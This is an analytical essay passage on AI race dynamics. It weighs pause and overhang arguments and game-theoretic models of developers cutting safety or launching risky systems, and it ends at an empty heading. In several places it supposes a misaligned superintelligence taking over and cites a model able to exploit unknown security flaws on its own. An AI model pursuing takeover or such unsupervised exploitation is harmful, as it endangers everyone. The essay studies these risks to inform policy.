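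Safety researchers can keep their access to AI models during a pause. In August 2026 OpenAI kept many Astra workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move. A longer slowdown could preserve access too, by stopping work on larger systems while letting researchers study the most advanced existing ones.

### The overhang argument

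Another argument against delay is that chips and methods may keep improving while nobody is using them to train larger systems. This unused potential is called an overhang. When the delay ends, developers could make one sudden jump in capability instead of several smaller steps, and safety researchers would never study the systems in between.

OpenAI used this argument in 2023 in favour of an early date. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought it safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, to arrive soon and be followed by a slow "takeoff" to much more powerful successors. Coordination seemed easier on a short timeline, and a sudden takeoff seemed less likely because less unused computing power would have built up. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to solve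 safety problems by experiment.

The logic is reasonable. If the first AGI needs nearly all the computing power anyone can assemble, its developers can't immediately train one a hundred times larger or run millions of copies, as they might if chips were plentiful. But the argument was based on how scarce chips were in 2023, and it gets weaker as they become less scarce.

OpenAI has been trying hard to make computing power less scarce. In February 2026 it was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on computing through 2030, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). By July the figure in an investor presentation was $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*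 says this covers 2026 to 2030 and is the company's largest expense. The real total may differ from these plans, but The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026.

Chips already in use can still be part of an overhang, because a company can move them from serving customers to one huge training run, or use them to run AI systems that do research. A defender of the 2023 argument could object that OpenAI needs many of its chips for customers, and that a developer that trains larger systems as soon as it can leaves little unused. But buying chips on this scale also encourages manufacturers to build more factories, which adds to the stock available at any later date. Nobody can use the 2023 argument unchanged to defend speed now, because it relied on a scarcity of chips that OpenAI has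 been eroding since. The company's spending doesn't prove that the argument was wrong or insincere.

### A two-year halt, worked through

How much capacity for larger training runs builds up during a halt depends on what the halt stops. That capacity grows as manufacturers make more and better chips, developers spend more so that a single run can use a larger share of them, and researchers find methods that need less computing for the same result. Multiplying the three growth factors gives the growth in effective training compute.

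As a rough example, suppose that every year the world's chip capacity doubles and the share used for the largest training run grows by half. Both rates are invented. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, the computing needed falls to an eighth in two years. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers couldn't test ideas in large runs, so the example assumes half the usual pace.

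| Growth after two years | No halt | Halt on large training runs only | Halt on large runs and chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip capacity | 4× | 4× | 1× |
| Share spent on the largest run | 2.25× | 2.25× | 2.25× |
| Methods | 8× | 2.8× | 2.8× |
| Effective training | 72× | 25× | 6.4× |

Without a halt, effective training compute grows 72-fold over the two years, in many steps. If the halt stops only large training runs, developers can make a 25-fold jump when it ends, equal to about eighteen months of ordinary progress. If it also stops chip production, the jump is 6.4-fold, or about ten months of progress. A 25-fold jump could skip one or two generations of models that people would have wanted to test, though it wouldn't make a system 25 times as capable.

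The size of the jump also determines how much of the delay remains. After a two-year halt on training runs alone, the jump makes up eighteen months, so the frontier is about six months behind where it would have been. If chip production stops as well, the frontier is about fourteen months behind. A halt therefore can't produce both a very large jump and a very large lasting delay. If methods kept improving at full speed and chip production continued, the overhang would cancel all of the delay except the time needed for the final training run.

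Investors could, however, lose interest during two years without bigger models, and the share going to the largest run would then grow less than the example assumes. Chip factories also can't always restart at once, which would make the jump in the last column even smaller. The example isn't a forecast, but it shows why stopping chip production makes such a difference.

### Whether the jump has to happen

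A regulator could spread out the jump by raising the limit on training threefold at a time, with six months of testing after each increase. Three increases would use up the 25-fold overhang in about eighteen months, roughly the pace at which training grew before the halt. Carlsmith thinks restraint should work more like this, with safety standards at each new level of development, than like a single pause followed by an unchanged race.

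This requires the regulator to keep its authority once the halt ends. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a halt that collapses than against one that ends on schedule. A halt could collapse because a government withdraws or companies stop complying. Anyone proposing a halt should explain what would happen if it failed after eighteen months.

Better methods also raise the performance achievable under a fixed computing limit every year. On the eight-month estimate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. To keep achievable performance steady, the limit would have to halve every eight months. Carlsmith suggests that computing limits could tighten over time for this reason. He thinks such limits could plausibly hold for at least a few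 years but is much more doubtful about decades. Progress on methods could slow without large experiments, as in the worked example, or speed up if AI takes over the research.

Acceleration is the other way to deal with an overhang, because using every chip as soon as it exists leaves nothing to pile up. Grace lists two versions of this idea. One is that faster work makes progress smoother, and the other is that speeding up now might force later progress to be slower. The second version works only if speeding up makes developers reach some limit sooner. Without such a limit, if every advance comes a year sooner, the steps are still the same size and the same distance apart, and safety researchers have a year less.

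Spending could be such a limit. If developers immediately put as much of the world's chip capacity into a single run as they ever will, effective training in the example would then grow by about 5.7 times a year rather than 8.5 times, because only chips and methods would still be improving. That would slow the later period, when extra time is probably worth most, but it would cause a sudden jump now. This would be worthwhile if current systems were harmless and the ceiling stayed where it was.

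Neither condition looks secure. OpenAI says that Astra has reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A large jump from there would start from a system that can already do harm. Acceleration also smooths later progress only if it uses up some resource faster than it attracts more of it. OpenAI's planned spending rose by more than 40% between February and July 2026, which suggests that success raises the limit on spending.

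### Time for everyone else

The rest of society needs time too. Altman's 2023 essay also argues that a gradual transition lets people, policymakers and institutions understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. But Carlsmith worries that the end of a long halt could release years of built-up progress on a society that hasn't adapted to it.

People adapt partly by using systems and seeing them fail. During a halt on larger training runs, they can keep doing this with existing models. A hospital can work out who is responsible when a diagnostic system makes a mistake, and a bank can learn which of its defences current models can break. Neither can learn much about abilities that no system has yet shown. Stopping chip production makes the eventual jump in capability smaller, but it also leaves fewer chips to run existing models, so fewer hospitals and banks would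 get this experience.

AI labour helps less with building institutions than with research. An AI could draft a liability law in minutes, but legislators would still have to agree on it and courts would need real cases to settle what it means. Bringing the whole schedule forward could therefore set institutions back more than safety researchers, who may at least have thousands of AI assistants to help make up for the lost time.

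## How a race makes developers give up safety for speed

In a race, developers may not use the time they have to make their systems safer, although the argument so far has mostly assumed that they do. A rival can pull ahead during a month of extra testing, so a company that would willingly do the testing if it had no competitors may skip it. The transition risk F then depends on how hard developers are competing, as well as on how much anyone knows about safety.

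*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

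A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

### Two teams that can see each other

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap D. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the other team can accept defeat. The leader's AI then succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the loser, so accepting defeat has an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Alternatively, the laggard can try to win by taking fewer precautions. To make up the gap, it has to set its own safety slightly below s − D, which is then also its expected payoff. Cutting safety to win is worthwhile if:

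s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to D/e without tempting the laggard to overtake it. If D/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. The paper's formula for the leader's safety level is thus the smaller of 1 and D/e.

If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. Doubling the gap to 0.6 while enmity stays at 1 would have the same effect. The laggard never builds an AI in any of these cases, so the danger comes entirely from the precautions that the leader gives up to stay in front.

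These percentages aren't estimates for real companies. The gap D is in units of safety, so converting a lead in months into D requires knowing how many precautions a developer can take in a month and how much they reduce the risk. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down, but some safety work, such as getting a system to follow instructions reliably, also makes a product more useful.

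### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even their own. They thought the second case was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. When μ is close to zero, the race depends almost entirely on who takes the fewest precautions, and every team drops all of them. Setting μ to 1 in the model's formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster.

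| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk is higher with five teams than with two in every row. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. The average gap between them is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five.

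When nobody knows anything, adding teams reduces safety for a different reason. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a danger of ε, but only in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). With more teams, each one is less likely to win and suffer from its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful.

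Information about capabilities can increase the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would make a difference. A team that knows its rival is right behind will give up almost all its precautions, but a team that knows neither side's capability has to choose one level of precaution for both close and easy races. Full openness can still be safer than partial secrecy, because a team that knows it is well ahead can take more precautions. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42% if both teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own.

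Extra teams can also lower the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is little comfort, since at these settings the effect appears only once the risk is already below about 5%.

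Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them. They also suggest keeping knowledge of capabilities private when enmity is high or skill matters a lot, but note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, every developer ends up with a product and chooses how powerful to make it. If any product's power crosses an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits everyone. Otherwise, a more powerful product has a better chance of winning a prize. In equilibrium, all the developers choose the same level of power, because one that is more cautious than the most reckless rival reduces its own chance of winning without making the world any safer.

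A single developer would be safer than two, but adding competitors beyond two reduces recklessness, because a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins when more developers are competing. The benefit of such an increase is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, so it falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.16 for five. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two is the worst number whenever the developer keenest to win would still lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning.

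The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens after the first success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first AI ends the race and only its safety matters, which fits a superintelligence that gives its owner a decisive advantage. Polborn's model fits a market in which several products compete. Even in such a market, two of his other results limit how reassuring it is to have more developers. The developer keenest to win determines how reckless all of them are, so a new entrant that is keener than the rest can make things worse. If a small advantage almost always decides the contest, all the developers become as reckless as possible, however little they value the prize compared with avoiding a catastrophe.

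### What happens if every developer gets more resources

Safety also needs researchers and computing power that a company could use to go faster. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this trade-off in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe, but it delays the arrival of artificial general intelligence and is less likely to reach it first.

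If the same total money and chips are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share of them into speed. AGI then arrives earlier and is more dangerous, so fragmentation raises F.

There is also a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, they expect to gain from achieving it, even allowing for the danger. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

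Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on F changes sign at the critical size. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work and also move faster, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Plausibly, firms that still expect to gain from AGI have something to protect, whereas firms in a crowded race mainly want to avoid losing to someone else.

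This matters for anything that speeds up every developer at once, such as cheaper chips or a published training method. With few enough firms, it could lower both parts of the total risk by shortening exposure to other dangers and making the launch safer. With too many firms, it would still shorten that exposure but would raise F, possibly enough to cancel the benefit.

Nobody has established which side of the critical size the real industry is on. Cheaper resources could also move it across by letting new firms afford to join. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. That would be a very different policy from subsidising chips for everyone, though both would speed up development.

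In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the effect of speeding up everyone depends on the type of help. If a new method adds the same amount to both teams' capabilities, the gap stays at 0.3 and the probability of disaster doesn't change. If it doubles both capabilities, the gap becomes 0.6 and, at an enmity of 1, the probability falls from 70% to 40%. If it mostly helps the laggard catch up, the gap shrinks and the probability rises.

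### When better safety knowledge leads to more risk-taking

A driver with better brakes may drive faster and lose some of the added safety. Economists call this risk compensation. The preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that risk compensation can make a race between states more dangerous overall.

In one model, two states learn about a technology over time. At each step, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster for both sides. Waiting has a benefit because a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

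In one example, enmity is fairly low at 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker, better-understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster per attempt. The states' choices depend on the risk of the most powerful version. If that risk is above about 20%, both states wait, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states use the most powerful version if it catches up. Below about 17%, each state uses the most powerful version it has at every stage.

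If safety researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% and the model's other settings stay the same, the overall chance of disaster in the model rises from about 4% to about 17%, because states that would have waited no longer do. Even a cut to 6% would leave the overall risk above the original 4% or so. Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, so these figures don't depend on the two sides failing to coordinate.

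Safety research is less likely to backfire when enmity is high. Bitter rivals are already willing to use their most powerful technology, so making it safer changes their behaviour less and is more likely to reduce the risk. Lower enmity never raises the overall risk in the model, but it does mean a safety advance must be larger to help.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found something similar for two companies deciding whether to release a system now or test it first. If the system is very likely to be unsafe, neither company releases it early. At a somewhat lower risk, fewer companies may release early than would maximise their combined profit, because each hopes to learn from the other's experience. At a still lower risk, both may rush to release, because the first to release gets a larger share of the market. Sometimes both rush only because each expects the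 other to.

Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent further harm. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty medical chatbot but not for a system that has taken over. If companies could not withdraw an unsafe system, they would have more reason to wait, but they would also have no safe way to learn from a rival's mistake.

Risk compensation somewhat weakens the case for delay. If competing developers use part of each safety advance to launch a more powerful system, the transition risk falls more slowly and waiting achieves less. But for the same reason, any safety research that AI systems do on a faster schedule may not all go towards safer launches.

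Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues' simpler model about close races. In the simpler model, widening the gap never increases the danger when capabilities are public, because the laggard never launches. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can launch first with a technology it barely understands. It will take that gamble if enmity is high, the technology has a decent chance of working, and it can't expect to win by waiting. The leader may then take more risk to finish first. In that case, the danger can fall if the laggard catches up. But if the laggard is too weak for the gamble to work, or doesn't much mind losing, it holds back, and a clear lead is safer than a tie.

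### An experiment with human players

These models assume that players calculate their best strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing one rival to develop a technology.

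In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they tied. A winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

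The results supported neither of the two main predictions registered before the experiment. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, with a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The level of risk may still have mattered. The group with a 10% maximum, which the experimenters added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper's regression estimates and discussion suggest that this group made more unsafe choices, as one would expect, but one figure caption says the opposite.

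The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. In the fullest version of the main analysis, when the race was about level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the analysis the experimenters had registered in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

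The evidence that falling behind made players less safe is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect reversed, and being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The experimenters chose all of these exploratory analyses after seeing their main predictions fail, and the paper warns against treating the results as proof of cause and effect.

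The prize may explain why even a 90% risk didn't deter people. In a nine-round race, the average length, a player who always chooses Safe against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe loses and collects about 5 units. A player who also always chooses Unsafe ties for first place and has a 10% chance of keeping 68 units, an average of about 7. That is slightly better, so a player needn't enjoy risk to choose Unsafe. Yet both players would have had 59 units if both had always chosen Safe.

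A laboratory faces a similar temptation if most of its customers and investors would leave after it lost the race. In other respects the players were quite unlike AI developers. About 44% of them were from South Africa and 11% from Poland, and they played for small sums over a few minutes. They had no staff who might object, no regulator and no reputation to protect. They could see exactly how far ahead their rival was and what it had just done, whereas AI companies and governments have to guess, and may believe they are behind when they aren't. The players also had to keep developing in every round, but OpenAI could reportedly shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

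The largest difference is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would harm the cautious developer along with the reckless one. The much higher stakes could make real developers more careful than the players were. But real developers could also be less careful, since one that expects its rival to launch anyway gains little protection from holding back. Stafford and colleagues modeled both kinds of risk and found that states cut corners under either, but only the risk of a shared disaster gave a state a reason to launch early to stop its rival from causing one.

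## Why acceleration makes a gamble more likely

A developer can keep all its precautions and still launch a system it doesn't trust, because it expects a rival to launch one anyway. Launching here means putting into use a system that could take over if it is misaligned. The argument that acceleration makes such a gamble more likely has four steps:

1. Developers learn how to build superintelligence before they learn how to make it safe.
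2. The leading developer has a rival close behind.
3. If the leader waits longer than its lead, the rival gets to decide whether to launch.
4. The leader prefers its own launch to the rival's, so it launches at a risk it would refuse if it were alone.

If the whole field moves faster, developers can build superintelligence earlier. Unless safety research speeds up just as much, they will know less about how to make it safe when they become able to build it. The leading developer's head start over its rivals doesn't grow, so it has no extra time to make up the difference.

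The last step can be rational even when the risk is high. With the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, and the same risk r for both systems, launching is worth 1 − r to the leader, and letting the rival launch is worth (1 − e)(1 − r), where e is again the enmity between them. Both values contain the factor 1 − r, so launching is better whenever there is any enmity, whether the risk is 1% or 90%. A leader that thinks its rival's system is more dangerous has even more reason to go first. The main reason it might wait is the hope that the rival will wait too.

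The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a similar choice in 1939. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, the bomb was no less dangerous, but he thought Germany was probably working on one, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

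### The same race four years earlier

In an invented example, the risk from launching starts at 50% and halves every three years as safety research progresses. The leader can build the system in year 10 and its rival in year 10.5. The rival will launch as soon as it can, so the leader waits to launch until just before year 10.5.

| What speeds up | Leader can build | Rival can build | Risk at launch |
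|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 10.5 | 4.4% |
| Both, by four years | Year 6 | Year 6.5 | 11.1% |
| Only the leader, by four years | Year 6 | Year 10.5 | 4.4% |
| The leader by four years, the rival by two through imitation | Year 6 | Year 8.5 | 7.0% |

Under Binder's rule, a leader with no rival and a background hazard of 0.1% a year would wait until the risk was about 0.4%, between years 20 and 21. So the leader in the first row is already gambling, and speeding up both developers makes the gamble two and a half times as dangerous.

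The launch risk in this example depends only on when the rival is ready, so speeding up the leader alone makes no difference, provided the leader waits. In the third row, though, the leader would have to keep a finished system unused for four and a half years while investors pressed for a return and spies tried to steal the system. Rivals would also learn from the leader's success, at least that such a system is possible. The last row is therefore more realistic than the third.

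Acceleration also shortens exposure to other dangers. If those dangers add a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the total risk is 5.4% on the original schedule and 11.7% when both developers are four years faster. The faster schedule would be safer only if the background hazard were above about 1.8% a year.

The example assumes that faster AI development does not speed up safety research. If it brought safety research forward by two of the four years, the launch risk would be 7.0% instead of 11.1%. If it brought safety research forward by all four, the launch would be as safe as without acceleration. Anyone who thinks acceleration is harmless in a race therefore has to argue that safety research will speed up as much as everything else.

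### Spending a lead on safety

Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer uses its head start to make its system safer. A single cautious developer can do this without anyone else's agreement, but only for as long as its lead lasts. In the example, a six-month lead lets the developer cut the risk from 5.0% in year 10 to 4.4%. A three-year lead would halve the risk to 2.5%.

The plan can also backfire. If a developer wants a lead it can use later, both it and its rival have a reason to hurry now. If each gains four years by hurrying, they are still half a year apart, but the leader launches at 11.1% risk instead of 4.4%, and both are worse off than if neither had tried to get ahead.

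A developer could instead slow down even though it will fall behind, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It might refuse to be the one that risks destroying humanity, even if someone else will take the risk anyway. It could still share safety research with the remaining developers. But they would still pose the danger it wanted to avoid, so dropping out helps mainly if they use its research or feel less pressure to hurry.

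### When restraint answers restraint

In the example, the rival always launches as soon as it can, but Carlsmith considers a case in which it might not. Two countries each decide whether to rush to superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country gets there first by rushing, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose you value a world led by your own country at 1, extinction at 0, and the shared order that follows mutual restraint at m. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and holding back is worth 0.9m, so holding back is the better choice if m is more than 5/9, or about 0.56. If you value the shared order halfway between a world led by your country and one led by the rival, m is above 5/9 whenever you value the rival-led world at more than 1/9.

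For the other values, the table below assumes that the rival's order is worth 0.5 to you, the shared order is worth 0.75, and each country has an even chance of winning if both rush.

| Value to you | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Here you do better by doing the same as your rival, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma you would do better by rushing no matter what the rival did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. A hunter who is confident that the other will join in does better to hunt the stag.

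In a stag hunt, holding back is in each side's interest if it is confident enough that the other will do the same. With the values in the table, holding back is the better choice if you think the rival is at least 46% likely to hold back too. Carlsmith warns that a country that assumes its rival will rush can cause the race it expected.

Acceleration could make mutual restraint harder. If an earlier start left so little time for safety work that even mutual restraint carried a 30% risk, you would need to be 86% confident that your rival would hold back, instead of 46%. But if acceleration only made rushing more dangerous, raising its risks from 50% and 60% to 60% and 70%, you would need to be only 31% confident. So acceleration undermines restraint when it makes restraint less useful, for example because other developers would soon catch up with both countries, but gives both sides a stronger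 reason to hold back when it mainly makes rushing more dangerous.

Certain beliefs can rule out mutual restraint. A government that puts the risk of rushing at 5%, and thinks restraint would lower it only to 1%, will hold back only if it values the shared order at more than 0.96. If it also expects to win, it will probably prefer a race to mutual restraint, and so won't want an agreement. One such government is enough to start a race, because its rival's best response is to rush as well. A government that considers its rival's rule nearly as bad as extinction may also refuse to hold back, even if it judges the danger accurately.

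Carlsmith also notes that restraint can be the best response even to a rival that rushes, if your own launch would add to the danger from the rival's instead of replacing it. Suppose the two countries' systems fail independently, either failure would kill everyone, and humanity's chance of survival is 40% if the rival launches alone but 20% if both launch. Even if you were sure to prevail whenever both launched and humanity survived, holding back would be better as long as you valued the rival's order more than half as much as your own.

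### How far two firms go before they stop

Carlsmith's countries choose only once, but real developers must repeatedly decide whether to go further. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models these repeated decisions as a race between two firms. It opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

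In the model, both firms advance at the same pace until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on the leading firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

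A firm that carries on for another month increases all its future profits by some percentage, but it risks losing them all. It should therefore continue only while the percentage gain is larger than the chance of disaster. For example, if a month's progress adds 3% to profits, the firm goes on at a monthly risk of 2% and stops when the risk reaches 3%. In symbols, let π(x, y) be the profit of a firm with technology x whose rival has technology y, and let λ(t) be the hazard rate at technology t. A firm level with its rival at t stops, if it treats the rival as frozen there, once:

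∂ log π(x, y)/∂x ≤ λ(t), evaluated at x = y = t

This gives the upper bound on how far the technology goes, as long as each firm immediately sees when the other stops. The firm's assumption is too optimistic, since a rival still advancing will reduce its profits. If continuing isn't worthwhile even under this assumption, the firm can safely stop, because it knows the rival will see it stop and do the same. The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist would stop. The last firm still advancing never stops earlier, because in the model a stronger rival never makes further progress less rewarding.

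In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for shares of a market that grows with their technology. If market shares don't depend on who is ahead, the paper's formulas and illustrative values imply that the firms stop once the total chance of disaster reaches about 22%. That figure is high because the firms count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else. If being ahead wins a moderately larger share, the chance rises to between 44% and 78%. The example shows how much risk competition can add even when firms see the danger correctly, though these figures aren't forecasts.

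Speeding up both firms wouldn't by itself change either bound. If they advanced twice as fast, the monthly gain in profit and the monthly risk would both double, so they would stop at the same technology in half the time. If the faster schedule also left less time for safety research and doubled the hazard at every level of technology, the firms would stop earlier, and the total chance of disaster at the upper bound would fall from 78% to 63%. Firms that see each other stop can respond to greater danger by stopping sooner, so the result is the opposite of what the gamble argument predicts.

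Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. In their numerical example, this requires an average delay fifteen times as long as the average time to disaster during a race. If firms detect a stop quickly enough, the race always ends, but each firm would rather stop second, so the technology goes somewhat past the upper bound. Acceleration makes this worse, because a rival that takes three months to notice a stop goes twice as far in that time if it is moving twice as fast.

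Low trust is a bigger problem. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. In the same example, with an average detection delay of twice the average time to disaster, three outcomes are possible:

- If each firm thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, the firms may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
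- Above about 17%, an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust rises. At 50% trust, its probability is at most about 4%.

These low thresholds come from an example with patient firms and extreme danger. Making the firms three times as impatient and cutting the hazard by 40% raises the first threshold from 9% to about 64%. Faster detection doesn't always help. At about 8% trust, moderately faster detection can destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, because each would rather continue until it sees the other stop. The detection delay then has to fall by roughly another three-quarters before stopping becomes an equilibrium again.

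The model also assumes that stopping removes the danger. If the danger continues afterwards, as a state risk does, firms compare the gain from progress with how quickly the danger is growing, not how high it is. A severe but constant danger gives them no reason to stop. Raising the danger by the same amount at every level of progress makes them race further, because they have less future profit to protect. AI could pose this kind of risk if systems already in use remained dangerous during a halt.

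### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers can also launch too early without any rivalry, because they estimate the risk differently. Suppose a system's true risk is 30%, and each developer will launch only if it estimates the risk at below 10%. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A single developer then has about a 9% chance of launching by mistake. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one launches is 38%.

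Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly deciding to launch, the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Even if every developer is careful and wants what is best for everyone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. The more developers there are, the further the most optimistic estimate tends to be from the truth.

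Acceleration can worsen the curse in two ways. Cheaper chips or published methods may allow more developers to build the system. Going from five developers to ten raises the chance of a mistaken launch from 38% to 62%. A faster schedule may also leave less time to measure the risk. If the standard deviation of the estimates rises from 15 to 25 points, the chance for five developers rises from 38% to 70%. If it falls to 7.5 points instead, the chance drops to about 2%, so time spent on better risk estimates could be very valuable.

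These figures assume that the developers make independent mistakes, but developers read the same research and use similar tests. If half the variance in their errors were common to all five, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 27% instead of 38%. The normal distribution is also a rough fit, because it allows estimates of the risk to fall below zero.

Developers who understand the curse can correct for it by asking what the risk would be if their estimate were the most optimistic. They would then demand stronger evidence before launching. The correction may need to be large. Even if each of the five launched only when it estimated the risk at zero or less, there would be an 11% chance that at least one would launch. A majority vote would work much better, with only a 0.7% chance that three or more of the five wrongly supported a launch. Without a formal vote, a developer could ask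 whether most of the others would approve.

Requiring everyone to agree causes the opposite mistake. If the true risk is only 5% and every developer has a veto, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five will block the launch. A treaty that needs every signatory's approval has a similar weakness, because one government that underestimates the danger can stop it from coming into force.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions usually keep the curse under control. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most when a technology is new, is poorly regulated, or has a small chance of causing extreme harm, and that all three apply to future AI.

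*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support discouraging people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice might not have improved the past, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often brought progress, but they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection has some force for publishing an unpopular idea, which others can answer if it is wrong, but much less for launching a superintelligence, because the historical record can't include a mistake that killed everyone.

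### How well the steps hold up

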